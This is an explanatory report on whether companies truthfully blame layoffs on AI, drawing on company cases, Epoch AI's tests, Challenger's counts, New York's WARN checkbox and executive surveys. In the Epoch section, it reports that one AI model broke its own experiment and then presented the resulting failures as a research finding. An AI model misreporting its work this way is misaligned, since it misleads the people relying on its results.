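The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that some companies say they are cutting jobs to free up money for AI. The clearest case is Atlassian, an Australian company that makes project-planning software. In March 2026 it cut about 1,600 people, 10 percent of its staff. Its chief executive, Mike Cannon-Brookes, said the savings would pay for investment in AI and in selling to large companies. He also said AI had changed which skills Atlassian needed and how many people it needed in some jobs.

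Atlassian's growth doesn't fit the usual explanation that companies overhired during the pandemic. It had under 9,000 employees in mid-2022 and almost 14,000 three years later, so most of the hiring came after the boom. Revenue was growing by more than 20 percent a year, although the company still made a loss. In October 2025 Cannon-Brookes had predicted that Atlassian would employ more engineers in five years. That prediction is consistent with the cuts, because a company can need money now and engineers later. He named no tool that had taken over the work of 1,600 people, and cutting jobs to free up money doesn't require one. It is unclear how much of the money went to AI and how much to sales, which Atlassian might have wanted to expand anyway.

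Meta dismissed nearly 8,000 people in 2026 and in May moved another 7,000 to work on AI tools and apps. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors in April that Meta was seeing more cases where one or two people built in a week what would once have taken dozens of people months. He was describing selected projects, so his remark doesn't show that AI replaced the people Meta dismissed. Meta told The Philadelphia Inquirer only that the reasons for its layoffs and transfers varied by team. It transferred almost as many people as it dismissed, which suggests that it was changing what its staff worked on as well as reducing their number.

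Dismissing 8,000 people would pay for little of Meta's spending on AI but could noticeably soften the effect of that spending on profits. If each of them cost $500,000 a year, Meta would save $4 billion a year, about 3 percent of the $125 billion that it planned to spend on data centres and other capital in 2026. But accountants spread capital spending over the life of the equipment. If Meta spread it evenly over five years, the spending would reduce each year's profit by $25 billion, and the savings on staff would offset 16 percent of that.

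Oracle, which sells databases and cloud computing, is harder to classify. In its June 2026 annual report, it disclosed that it had 21,000 fewer employees than a year earlier, a 13 percent drop. It wrote that its use of AI had "resulted, and may continue to result, in reductions to our workforce", according to poweredbyai.app's *The running list* (2026). A company can face legal penalties for misleading investors in such a filing, which makes the statement more credible than a podcast remark. But Oracle did not say how many jobs were lost to AI, and its statement would be true whether the number was 50 or 20,000.

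Two other explanations for Oracle's cuts are at least as plausible. Oracle added about 28,000 people in 2022 by buying Cerner, which makes software for hospitals, and buyers often cut staff for years after a merger. It was also raising between $45 billion and $50 billion in 2026 to build data centres, mostly for AI customers, and may have made most of the cuts to help pay for the construction.

| Company and cut | Hiring beforehand | Money | Tool and work named | Afterwards |
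|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block: about 4,000, February 2026 | More than tripled, 2019–2023 | Profit rising, shares lagging | Goose, but not which jobs | More stress on removing managers |
| Amazon: 30,000, October 2025 and January 2026 | Doubled, 2019–2021, with warehouses | Sales rising | None | Chief executive said AI did not drive the October cut |
| Salesforce: about 4,000 support jobs, 2025 | Up about 60 percent, 2020–2023 | Revenue rising | Agentforce, answering customers | Moved hundreds to other work |
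| Atlassian: about 1,600, March 2026 | Up more than half, 2022–2025 | Revenue rising, but a loss | None | Had earlier forecast more engineers |
| Meta: nearly 8,000, 2026 | Large cuts in 2022–2023, then growth | Very high AI spending | Examples of projects only | Moved 7,000 to AI work |
| Oracle: 21,000, year to mid-2026 | Gained 28,000 by buying Cerner | Record revenue, heavy borrowing | None | Warned of further cuts |

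None of these six companies had falling sales, which counts against the view that companies blame AI mainly to hide failure. It fits better with the idea that healthy companies had staff they could do without, or wanted to spend the money on something else.

### Whether AI could do the work

Andreessen had said that AI could not do any of these jobs before December 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested a similar claim in early 2026, when its researcher Anson Ho tried to get AI to do several of his own tasks. One was to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than forty parameters. The AI failed every task by Epoch AI's standard, which required a result good enough that Ho would want to use it in practice.

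The group repeated the exercise on a larger scale in October. Six leading models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received a workspace, a Google account and about the same background information as a new employee. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

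*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65 percent of the requirements that Epoch sets for its staff. The paper stresses that this still meant failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one experiment GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return any answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models it was studying, a mistake that a manager would have published after dismissing the researcher responsible for checking the work.

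In November Epoch tested newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that ranked highest on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

These results make it unlikely that AI could have done the whole job of a researcher, or a similarly varied office job, when Block announced its layoffs in February. If the models available in November still failed these tasks, those available in February would almost certainly have failed them too. But a model's success in November doesn't show that a company could have relied on AI in February, and a failure in February is no reason to doubt a company that cuts the same kind of job in December.

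Epoch removed basic chart-making from its October test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing the task means the test somewhat understates what AI can do, since models will always fail the remaining tasks if researchers take out each one the models master.

Whether AI can replace workers depends as much on the kind of work as on the date. Hong and colleagues found that the models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgment. Helping a customer who has forgotten a password is more clearly defined than designing an experiment. Salesforce replacing support staff in 2025 is therefore consistent with Epoch being unable to replace its researchers late in 2026. Block is harder to judge because it cut almost half the company,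 which must have included people doing both kinds of work.

It is also difficult to expose AI washing with such tests because companies can cut jobs without handing any whole job to a machine. Suppose ten programmers use AI to draft their code, and each task takes 30 percent less time, including the time they spend checking and correcting the draft. Seven people can now do the work of ten, even though the AI would fail every task working alone. If the company has no use for extra code, it can dismiss three programmers, and AI will have taken over their share of the work. Epoch's results rule out a company run by AI in 2026, but AI could still let a company employ 30 percent fewer people.

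### How common each kind of cut is

These cases show that replacement cuts, financing cuts, anticipatory cuts and probable AI washing all occur. Some anticipatory cuts are announced years ahead. Lufthansa said in September 2025 that it would eliminate 4,000 administrative jobs by the end of the decade, partly because of AI, and the Dutch bank ING put nearly 1,000 jobs at risk for similar reasons, according to Bloomberg's *Companies Are Warming Up to Saying AI Is the Reason* (2025). A collection of cases like this can't show what share of layoffs each kind makes up.

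One reason is that the collections start from companies that mentioned AI, or that journalists connected with it, so they leave out companies that AI affected but that gave other reasons. Fortune (2025) reported that Intel planned to cut its core workforce from 99,500 to 75,000 in a year because it had fallen behind rivals such as Nvidia. Nvidia's lead came largely from selling chips for AI, so some of those Intel employees might have kept their jobs if AI had never existed. Microsoft cut about 15,000 jobs in two rounds that same year and cited organisational changes, but it was also spending heavily on data centres, so AI may have played a part there too.

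Business Insider's 17 companies are also too few to show how common AI washing is. If they were a random sample of all companies that credit AI with layoffs, and someone with access to their internal documents found AI washing at five of them, the best estimate would be 29 percent. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 56 percent. The 17 are not a random sample, because large, well-known companies attract more reporters.

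Counting jobs instead of companies makes the result depend on a few very large employers. The six companies in the table cut about 69,000 jobs, 30,000 of them at Amazon. Someone who classifies both of Amazon's rounds as AI washing will count at least 44 percent of these job losses that way, while someone who takes Jassy's "not right now" to mean that Amazon was preparing for AI could use the same documents to put the share close to zero.

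## Counts of stated reasons and official layoff notices

The largest collection of reasons American employers give for layoffs comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that companies hire to help dismissed employees find new jobs. Each month it publishes the number of job cuts employers have announced, sorted by industry, state and reason. Its figures cover hundreds of thousands of jobs a year, so they don't depend on a journalist's selection of 17 companies. State governments collect a second set of reasons in the notices that employers must file before a large layoff. Companies write press releases for reporters and investors and these notices for officials, so comparing the two is one of the few ways to test whether companies change their stated reasons to suit the audience.

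### How Challenger builds its count

Challenger starts by collecting layoff plans. CME Group (2026), which runs financial exchanges, says the count draws on mass-layoff data from state labour departments. Employers usually file state notices only two or three months before layoffs, but Challenger's November 2026 report covers a Procter & Gamble plan that runs to 2030, so Challenger must also use companies' own announcements.

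Challenger sorts each layoff plan by month of announcement, industry and state, and records the employer's stated reason. The reasons include restructuring, store or department closings, and market and economic conditions. It has counted AI separately since 2023, when employers first cited it, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025).

Challenger seems to assign each job cut only one reason. Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) added the November cuts attributed to AI to those attributed to economic conditions and got 61 percent of the month's total. That sum would count some jobs twice if Challenger had filed them under both reasons. But employers often give several reasons. P&G named AI among others, and the insurer Allstate called it a factor. If Challenger files such a cut under AI, the AI total includes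 jobs that the employer attributed only partly to AI, and if it files the cut under restructuring, the AI total leaves those jobs out.

Challenger doesn't verify what employers tell the public. The invented firm credited AI with all 1,000 of its job cuts, so Challenger would count all 1,000 under AI, although 600 would have happened anyway. If the firm had said "restructuring", Challenger would have counted none under AI, although AI caused 400. If a homework-help website lost its customers to chatbots, Challenger would probably list its job cuts under economic conditions. The count can therefore be too high or too low, and collecting more announcements wouldn't correct either error.

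Challenger's own wording can obscure this. Its report for November 2025 called AI "responsible for 54,694 layoff plans". That December, *Congressional Report into AI's Impact on American Jobs (2025)*, from the Office of Rep. Foushee, listed the same number as "jobs lost in 2025 specifically cited as AI-related reductions". This wording shows that AI was a stated reason, but it describes planned layoffs as completed job losses.

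### The figures for 2025 and 2026

| Period | Cuts credited to AI | All announced cuts | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 31,039 | 153,074 | 20% |
| November 2025 | 6,280 | 71,321 | 9% |
| January–November 2025 | 54,694 | 1,170,821 | 4.7% |
| March 2026 | 15,341 | 60,620 | 25% |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 97,006 | 40% |
| January–July 2026 | 112,713 | 477,033 | 24% |
| August–October 2026 | 8,688 | 140,156 | 6% |
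| November 2026 | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |
| January–November 2026 | 142,393 | 692,510 | 21% |

AI's 4.7 percent share of job cuts in the first eleven months of 2025 matches the figure that David Sacks quoted that December. A year later the share was 21 percent, partly because federal cost-cutting had raised the total number of job cuts in 2025. Challenger attributed 293,753 cuts that year to the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, and another 20,976 to the resulting loss of federal money. Without those cuts, AI's share in 2025 would have been 6.4 percent. The number of cuts credited to AI still rose by 160 percent.

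The number of job cuts that employers attribute to AI varies widely from month to month. Fortune (2025) reported 31,039 such cuts in October 2025, which turned out to be more than half of the year's AI-attributed total. Challenger, Gray & Christmas's *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) lists 142 for December.

By March 2026, AI was the leading stated reason for job cuts, according to Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated*. It still led in May, for the third month in a row, according to *AI remains top reason for US job cuts for third straight month* (Revell, 2026). Employers had attributed 112,713 job cuts to AI by the end of July, Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reported. They attributed only 8,688 more to AI over the next three months, including 1,265 in October, and then 20,992 in November.

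A few large employers probably dominate the count of job cuts credited to AI. March, May and November supplied 53 percent of those cuts in the first eleven months of 2026. A general fall in layoffs doesn't explain the quiet months, because AI's share of all cuts also fell, from 24 percent to 6. Changes in AI's abilities don't explain them either, since those abilities can't have declined in August and recovered in November. Amazon's 14,000 cuts in October 2025 came with a letter that called AI transformative. If Challenger filed them under AI, they made up 45 percent of the cuts credited to AI that month, and Andy Jassy's statement two days later that AI had not driven them would undermine that part of the apparent surge.

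These swings make the monthly total a poor measure of how fast AI is replacing people. They also give little support to Kratsios's claim. Companies with weak sales or too many staff had as much reason to use AI as an excuse in September as in May, yet from August to October employers gave some other reason for 94 percent of the cuts they announced. Kratsios made his remark in early August, and criticism of that sort may have made companies more careful for a while, but three months is too short a period to tell.

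The count also limits how common AI washing could be. Employers gave reasons other than AI for 79 percent of the cuts they announced between January and November 2026, so even if every company that named AI was using it as an excuse, AI washing would involve no more than 21 percent of announced cuts.

The mix of industries that cited AI was different in November than in earlier months. Technology companies announced only 6,949 cuts, so at least 14,043 of the cuts attributed to AI, or two-thirds, came from other industries. In May, technology companies announced 38,242 cuts, almost exactly the number attributed to AI that month. A software company that attributes a layoff to AI may be advertising its own product, as Marc Benioff was at Salesforce. P&G and Allstate, which sell detergent and insurance, don't have that motive, but they may still want to impress shareholders.

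### Procter & Gamble's plan for 2030

P&G said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce, which makes and ships its goods, by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) mentioned the plan in explaining why consumer products companies announced 16,807 job cuts that month, the most since at least 2012. *More Than 7,600 Workers Hit by Pre-Thanksgiving Layoff Announcements* (Puri, 2026) put P&G's planned cuts at 7,000.

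If Challenger attributed 7,000 P&G job cuts to AI, that one plan supplied a third of the cuts credited to AI in November. Challenger may have attributed many more to AI, in which case P&G's four-year plan could account for most of the month's AI total. Employers in Ohio, where P&G has its headquarters, announced 15,790 cuts in November, up from 1,380 a year earlier, and P&G is the obvious explanation for most of that increase.

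Very few of these jobs can have disappeared by the end of November. If spread evenly over four years, the 7,000 cuts would come to about 150 a month. P&G might also reach its target without laying anyone off. If 6 percent of its product-supply workers retired or resigned each year and P&G replaced none of them, that workforce would shrink by 22 percent in four years.

P&G's plan depends partly on what machines will be able to do later in the decade, so it would make many of the job cuts in anticipation, and AI could be a real cause of them. But manufacturers were automating their factories long before modern AI. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) described P&G's method as automation, and Andy Challenger, chief revenue officer of Challenger, Gray & Christmas, spoke of companies "tying AI and automation to long-term plans". P&G would probably have bought better packing and warehouse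 machines by 2030 even without chatbots. The jobs those machines eliminate would have gone anyway, as Kratsios suggested, although P&G could still honestly blame technology.

Allstate's case is closer to what people usually mean by an AI layoff, since much of an insurer's work is reading claims, answering customers and updating records. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November, more than in any other month on record. CFi.CN reported that Allstate was reducing staff as part of an AI efficiency project, but Allstate called AI only a factor. That description would be accurate whether AI explained a tenth of the cuts or nine-tenths, so outsiders can learn little from it and would struggle to disprove it.

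### AI-credited cuts beside all layoffs

Employers attribute few job cuts to AI compared with the ordinary turnover of the American labour market. 24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026) reported that 181,000 people filed new claims for unemployment benefits in one week in late 2026, the lowest number since 1969. Even that was more than the 142,393 cuts that employers had attributed to AI in eleven months.

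The standard measure of layoffs is the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), a monthly Bureau of Labor Statistics survey of a sample of employers. In 2025 it showed roughly 1.7 million layoffs and discharges a month. At that pace, employers would have let go about 18.7 million people between January and November 2026, and the cuts attributed to AI would equal 0.8 percent of them. The share would be 0.9 percent at 1.5 million layoffs a month and 0.6 percent at 2 million. Even the 38,579 cuts attributed to AI in May would equal only about 2 percent of a typical month's layoffs.

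Challenger counts planned job cuts, while JOLTS counts people who have actually lost their jobs, including those fired for poor work and those whose seasonal or temporary jobs ended. The 0.8 percent figure therefore doesn't measure the share of layoffs caused by AI. P&G's cuts enter Challenger's total at once, but any dismissals will enter JOLTS month by month until 2030, and jobs P&G leaves unfilled after resignations will never count there as layoffs. CME Group also warns that Challenger's count doesn't separate immediate layoffs from later ones.

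Challenger also misses most layoffs. The 692,510 cuts it recorded from January to November 2026 equal less than 4 percent of the 18.7 million. A small accounting firm that replaces its bookkeeper with software doesn't issue a press release, and JOLTS doesn't record employers' reasons, so neither source will connect the lost job with AI.

The comparison shows that layoffs publicly credited to AI do not make up a large part of American job loss. It provides little evidence about Kratsios's claim, which concerned the honesty of the companies that blame AI, because the number of jobs could be small whether those companies are all telling the truth or all exaggerating.

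*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs compared 208,000 layoffs blamed on AI with 319,000 new construction jobs building data centres. The difference is a gain of 111,000 jobs, but the layoff count depends on the reasons employers chose to give. If half of those layoffs would have happened without AI, the gain would be 215,000. There might be no gain if AI caused many layoffs that companies blamed on something else.

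### New York's checkbox

The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires larger employers to give workers and state officials 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. New York's stricter version covers private businesses with 50 or more full-time employees in the state (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025, *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*). In March 2025, on Governor Kathy Hochul's instructions, the state's Labor Department added a checkbox to its WARN notice form. Employers are supposed to tick it if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoff, and name the technology.

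No employer ticked the AI or automation box on New York's layoff notices in the first year. By February 2026, the state had received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, covering nearly 28,300 workers, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?*. In May, National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) still found no employer that had reported AI or automation as a cause. In December, Giella (2026) repeated in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* that there had been none "in the year since" New York added the box. That phrase may refer to the earlier counts, so it doesn't quite establish that the number was still zero in late 2026.

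Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, cites the New York form as evidence that stories about AI replacing software engineers are based on AI washing. If companies blame AI because it sounds good, they probably wouldn't do so on a government form that few reporters read. If a company credited AI in its press release but left the box blank for the same layoff, the official account would support Kratsios.

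The zero would be very surprising if one in twenty of the 162 employers had publicly attributed layoffs to AI and each of those would also have ticked the box. The chance of finding no ticks would then be about 1 in 4,000. If only one in a hundred had done so, the chance would be about 1 in 5, and the zero would be unremarkable. Challenger's 4.7 percent for 2025 doesn't settle which share is closer, because it is a share of jobs. A few very large companies account for many of the jobs credited to AI, so the share of employers could be much smaller.

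The dates also weaken the comparison. Most of the notices in the February count date from 2025, when employers rarely named AI as a reason except in October. The large monthly totals of March and May 2026 came after that count.

Amazon is the company most likely to have told the public one thing and the state another. Its October 2025 cuts included nearly 700 jobs in New York City, according to the Office of Rep. Foushee, enough to normally require a notice. If Amazon filed one, it must have left the box blank, since every employer did. But a blank box would be consistent with Jassy's statement by then that AI was not behind the cuts. It would conflict only with the impression that many readers took from Beth Galetti's letter.

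### Innocent reasons for a blank box

Employers might leave the box blank because they don't know what it means. National Law Review points out that New York never amended its WARN law to match the new form, so employers may wonder whether they have to answer. But employment lawyers Gutstein and Uddin treat the disclosure as required. Employers may also be unsure whether their software counts as "technological innovation or automation", or whether AI has to be the only reason for the layoff. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" until the state provides clear guidance.

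An employer that understands the question may still have no technology to name in the next box. A bank that dismisses 200 analysts because it expects AI to do their work next year hasn't yet replaced them with any technology, and a software company that cuts staff to pay for data centres hasn't automated their jobs. Both could truthfully attribute the layoffs to AI in public and have a reasonable argument for leaving the form blank. A difference between the press release and the form therefore isn't proof of AI washing when a company cuts jobs in anticipation of AI or to fund it.

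Some job cuts caused by AI don't appear on the form. Salesforce shrank its support staff partly by leaving vacancies unfilled and moving people to other departments, neither of which requires a notice. The form also wouldn't cover a call centre in Arizona or the Philippines that a Manhattan company replaced with AI. And there may have been very few AI layoffs in New York, which is what firms in the region reported in a survey published on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics.

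A less innocent explanation is that employers are hiding AI's role. When Hochul announced the policy, Bloomberg Government's *AI's Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) warned that companies might be reluctant to admit that technology had replaced workers. This is nearly the opposite of Kratsios's view that companies like to blame AI. Both could be true of the same company if its executives boast to investors about AI while its lawyers avoid telling the state that AI has replaced workers. In that case, the press release would be more accurate than the state form, and the blank box would be evidence against Kratsios's claim.

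The form also lets employers say very little, so an official notice may reveal little about the reason for a layoff of any kind. In November 2026 the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges filed a closure notice covering 731 workers at its Fifth Avenue office. The state's records give the reason as "Other", according to Money Tracker Daily's *Weil, Gotshal & Manges Layoffs in New York* (2026). That entry does not suggest that AI was involved.

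### Whether a false public reason carries legal risk

Private employers in the United States can generally dismiss people for any reason the law doesn't forbid. They don't owe the public an explanation for a layoff, and they are mostly free to decide what to say about it. If a company blames AI for a cut it made because of weak sales, the dismissed employees usually have no legal remedy for the false explanation.

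The main risk comes from investors. Securities law forbids a public company from misleading them about anything important to the value of its shares. If a chief executive said that AI had replaced 2,000 people, knowing the real reason was a collapse in orders, shareholders who later lost money could sue. They would have to prove that the statement was false, that the executive knew this or was reckless, and that it affected the share price. That would usually mean showing what the company would have done without AI, which outsiders can't observe.

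Forecasts are even harder to challenge. American law protects companies' predictions if they come with suitable warnings, so "AI will let us operate with fewer people" is much safer to say than "AI has replaced these people". Regulators have punished false claims about AI in other settings. In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for overstating their use of AI. But those firms had misled people about the services they were selling, which is easier to prove than the true cause of a layoff.

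The risk of discrimination claims also gives companies a reason to be vaguer on official forms than in interviews, whatever the cause of the layoff. If an employer says that AI took over certain jobs and a dismissed worker of 60 finds a younger person doing her job, the false explanation can help her persuade a jury that age was the real reason. A cautious lawyer will therefore prefer general words such as "restructuring" on any document that might end up in court.

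A company that dishonestly blames AI for layoffs in a press release therefore runs a small legal risk, mainly when its claim is specific. Allstate's statement that "AI was a factor" is almost impossible to disprove. If companies do engage in AI washing, the law gives them a reason to be vague, and most of the large companies that named AI have used vague terms.

### Laws and bills that would require more reporting

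California went further than New York on September 30, 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 951, which requires employers to say in their layoff notices when AI or other automated technology caused a mass layoff, relocation or termination. The law does not change the thresholds, the 60-day notice period or the penalties, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. California's Employment Development Department will have to publish a quarterly statewide summary of these job losses and study AI's effect on hiring.

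California has a large technology industry, and employers there announced 137,050 job cuts between January and November 2026, a fifth of the national total. But California's law applies when AI "caused" the layoff, whereas New York's form also covers technology that contributed to it. An employer with several reasons for a layoff could argue that AI wasn't the cause, even if it was one of them.

Governor Ned Lamont signed Connecticut's law in June, and it took effect in October. Giella reports that employers filing WARN notices there must consider whether the cuts are connected to AI or other technological changes. "Connected to" is broader than "caused by", and could cover cuts made in anticipation of AI and perhaps some made to pay for it.

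New York's legislature has tried to fill the gaps in the state's system. In June 2026 both houses passed a bill that would require companies with more than 50 employees to report annually on AI's effect on their hiring and business practices, according to Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). Its sponsors, Michelle Hinchey and Harry Bronson, joined union leaders in August to urge Hochul to sign it, according to New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). She had not yet decided on September 4, when *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026) appeared. National Law Review described a similar proposal that would also cover positions left unfilled because of AI. That would capture reductions like the one at Salesforce, which does not appear in any layoff notice.

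A more demanding New York proposal, the automation displacement protection act, would apply when AI or automation caused job losses "in whole or in substantial part". Employers would have to describe the tasks they were automating and name the system's supplier. They would also owe affected workers 90 days of continued work or pay, or a place in a retraining programme. Wilful violations could cost up to $10,000 a day, and violators could lose state grants, loans and tax incentives for five years.

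Details of tasks and suppliers would let officials check a company's explanation, which a ticked box does not. But under the act, an employer that blamed falling demand instead of AI would avoid paying 90 days of extra wages unless the state could prove it wrong, so the official count of AI layoffs might end up too low. New York's current checkbox has a different weakness, because employers gain nothing by ticking it and may lose nothing by leaving it blank.

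Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025. Under the bill, companies and federal agencies would have to tell the Labor Department about layoffs connected with AI, and the department would publish the results. Representatives Steven Horsford and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and James Moylan, Guam's Republican delegate, introduced a House version in June 2026. Jacobs said it would also provide data on hiring, retraining and the risk of displacement. Congress had not passed either version by early December.

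A national report would still rely on what employers chose to say. It would improve on Challenger's count by covering companies that make no public announcement, and it would provide official statements to compare with press releases. A company that had exaggerated AI's role in public would have to repeat the exaggeration to the government or contradict itself. To test Kratsios's causal claim, the department would need to ask how many jobs AI already does, how many the employer cut in expectation of AI or to pay for it, and how many it had planned to cut before considering AI.

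California's SB 951 takes effect in July 2027, so the first quarterly figures under the law can't appear before the second half of that year.

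## What employers say in surveys

Press releases and layoff notices identify the company, so their writers have an audience to please or a lawyer to satisfy. A finance chief answering a confidential survey can't impress anyone by blaming AI or embarrass the company by admitting to over-hiring. If companies name AI mainly because of how it sounds, they should name it less often in confidential surveys.

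A confidential survey is still unreliable if the wrong people answer it. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) warn in *Firm Data on AI* that up to 80 percent of respondents can be impostors in paid online surveys of groups such as senior executives. The American and British surveys in their study recruit executives by telephone and don't pay them.

Honest executives may also not know the cause of a layoff. For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026), Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues asked finance chiefs how much AI had raised output per worker in 2025. The average answer was 1.8 percent, but the changes in revenue and staff that the same executives attributed to AI implied a gain of only about 0.4 to 0.8 percent, depending on the industry. The economists think this is probably because some benefits have not reached revenue yet. Another possibility is that executives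 overestimate AI's effect on productivity, in which case they may also overestimate its role in layoffs.

### Effects that firms have already seen

In August 2026, several news outlets reported that more than 90 percent of executives had seen no effect of AI on employment at their own firms. *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity* (Tangermann, 2026) presented this figure as the latest evidence. The figure came from the paper by Yotzov and colleagues, which first appeared in February. The executives answered the survey between November 2025 and January 2026, before Block's layoff and before the months in 2026 when employers attributed the most job cuts to AI.

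The study, still the best of its kind, covers nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Macquarie University asked them how "the adoption of artificial intelligence technologies" had affected their number of employees over the past three years. The five possible answers ranged from a rise of more than 5 percent to a fall of more than 5 percent. In the United States, 89 percent chose no effect, and the average effect was a fall of 0.09 percent. Britain's average was a slightly larger fall, while German and Australian firms reported small increases.

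Because the question was about "adoption" of AI, executives could reasonably leave out layoffs made to fund AI spending and jobs lost when customers switched to AI products. Their answers are therefore much better evidence about layoffs that replace workers with AI than about the other ways AI can lead to job losses.

More recent figures come from the New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026), which covers firms in New York and northern New Jersey. In August 2026, 4 percent of the service firms that used AI said they had laid off workers because of it in the past six months, up from 1 percent a year earlier. No manufacturer reported such layoffs in either year. The share of service firms using AI also rose, from 40 to 61 percent, so the share of all service firms with AI layoffs grew roughly sixfold but remained small, going from about 0.4 to 2.4 percent.

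In the same survey, about 15 percent of the service firms using AI said they had hired fewer workers than they would have without it, and 13 percent said they had hired more. These answers are close to the counterfactual test, but they cover only hiring. Retraining was much more common than either, at just over a third of firms. Most of these firms had little opportunity to replace anyone, because at the median firm only 17 percent of the staff used AI.

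The Dallas Fed's survey results for Texas are similar. In December 2025, it reported that AI had little effect on businesses' demand for workers, although more of them were using AI than that May. When it next asked about AI, in May 2026, two-thirds of 313 firms were using it, the same share as in December (*Special Questions*, 2026).

These surveys make it unlikely that AI had led to layoffs at more than a small minority of ordinary firms by the summer of 2026. They support Kevin Hassett's statement that AI job losses were not visible in the data more than they support Kratsios's claim, which was about the companies that publicly blame AI. If one firm in ten has cut staff because of AI, and only those firms say so in public, 90 percent of executives will report no effect and every announcement will be true. To find out whether a company exaggerated, a researcher would have to ask it in confidence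 about a layoff it had publicly blamed on AI.

### How 90 percent can hide large cuts

Suppose an economy has 91 firms. Ninety of them employ 1,000 people each and have seen no effect from AI. The other employs 10,000 and lays off 4,000 of them because of AI, much as Block said it was doing.

| Way of measuring | Result |
|---|---|
| Firms that saw no effect | 99% |
| Workers whose firm saw no effect | 90% |
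| Jobs lost to AI | 4,000, or 4% |
| Jobs lost if any large cut counts as 7.5% | 750, or 0.75% |

A survey that counted every firm equally would show almost no sign of the 4,000 dismissals. Yotzov and colleagues partly avoid this problem by giving firms with more staff more weight in their American, British and German results. Their US figure of 89 percent therefore means that firms employing about 89 percent of workers saw no effect, which is stronger evidence than the headlines about "90 percent of executives" conveyed.

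To calculate an average, the economists treated every fall of more than 5 percent (the last row of the table) as a fall of 7.5 percent. That is reasonable for most firms, but it would shrink a cut like Block's to less than a fifth of its real size, and weighting doesn't correct this. The American survey also gets only about 1,000 responses a month, so it could easily miss the handful of companies that account for most of the cuts credited to AI.

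Those cuts are also too few to show up in a national average. Challenger counted 142,393 in the first eleven months of 2026, about 0.1 percent of the roughly 136 million workers implied by Baslandze and colleagues' estimates.

Large employers give different answers from small ones. Baslandze and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 finance chiefs and other senior financial executives between November 2025 and January 2026, mostly through a panel that Duke University runs with the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta. AI's overall effect on employment in 2025 was close to zero. Among firms that had invested in AI, larger ones tended to report that it had reduced their staff, while smaller ones were more likely to report gains. The economists suggest that this is because large firms have more people doing narrow, repetitive jobs and more to gain from cutting their wage bills.

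Surveys that leave out small firms produce much higher figures. Gartner, a research company, surveyed 350 executives at businesses with revenue of at least $1 billion. Among the businesses that had tried AI or autonomous technology, 80 percent reported workforce reductions, according to Fortune (2026). Some of them may have cut jobs for reasons unrelated to AI, so the figure doesn't measure cuts caused by AI. Gartner also found that companies cut jobs whether or not the technology was producing a return. That is consistent with Kratsios's claim, but it could also happen if executives cut jobs because they expected returns later. S&P Global likewise found that large enterprises had shifted towards job losses from AI over the past year.

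The finance chiefs mentioned AI replacing office and administrative work about twice as often as improving it. For computing jobs, including software development, they mentioned replacement about 60 percent as often as improvement. On that evidence, a claim that AI replaced laid-off workers is more believable from an insurer such as Allstate than from a software company that dismisses programmers.

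### Cuts made in expectation of AI

The best-known evidence that companies cut jobs in anticipation of AI's effects is a December 2025 survey of 1,006 senior executives. Thomas Davenport, a professor at Babson College, and Laks Srinivasan, co-founder of the Return on AI Institute, used it for their Harvard Business Review article "Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential, Not Its Performance". The institute published a fuller report in March 2026. The respondents came from 11 countries and 32 industries, according to HRTech Cube's *Study*.

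Only 2 percent of the organisations surveyed had made large cuts tied to AI they had put to use, while 60 percent had made or planned cuts in anticipation of AI. About 90 percent had reduced or frozen hiring for the same reason. According to HCAMag's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential*, Davenport and Srinivasan concluded that anticipatory cuts were thirty times as common as cuts tied to AI in use.

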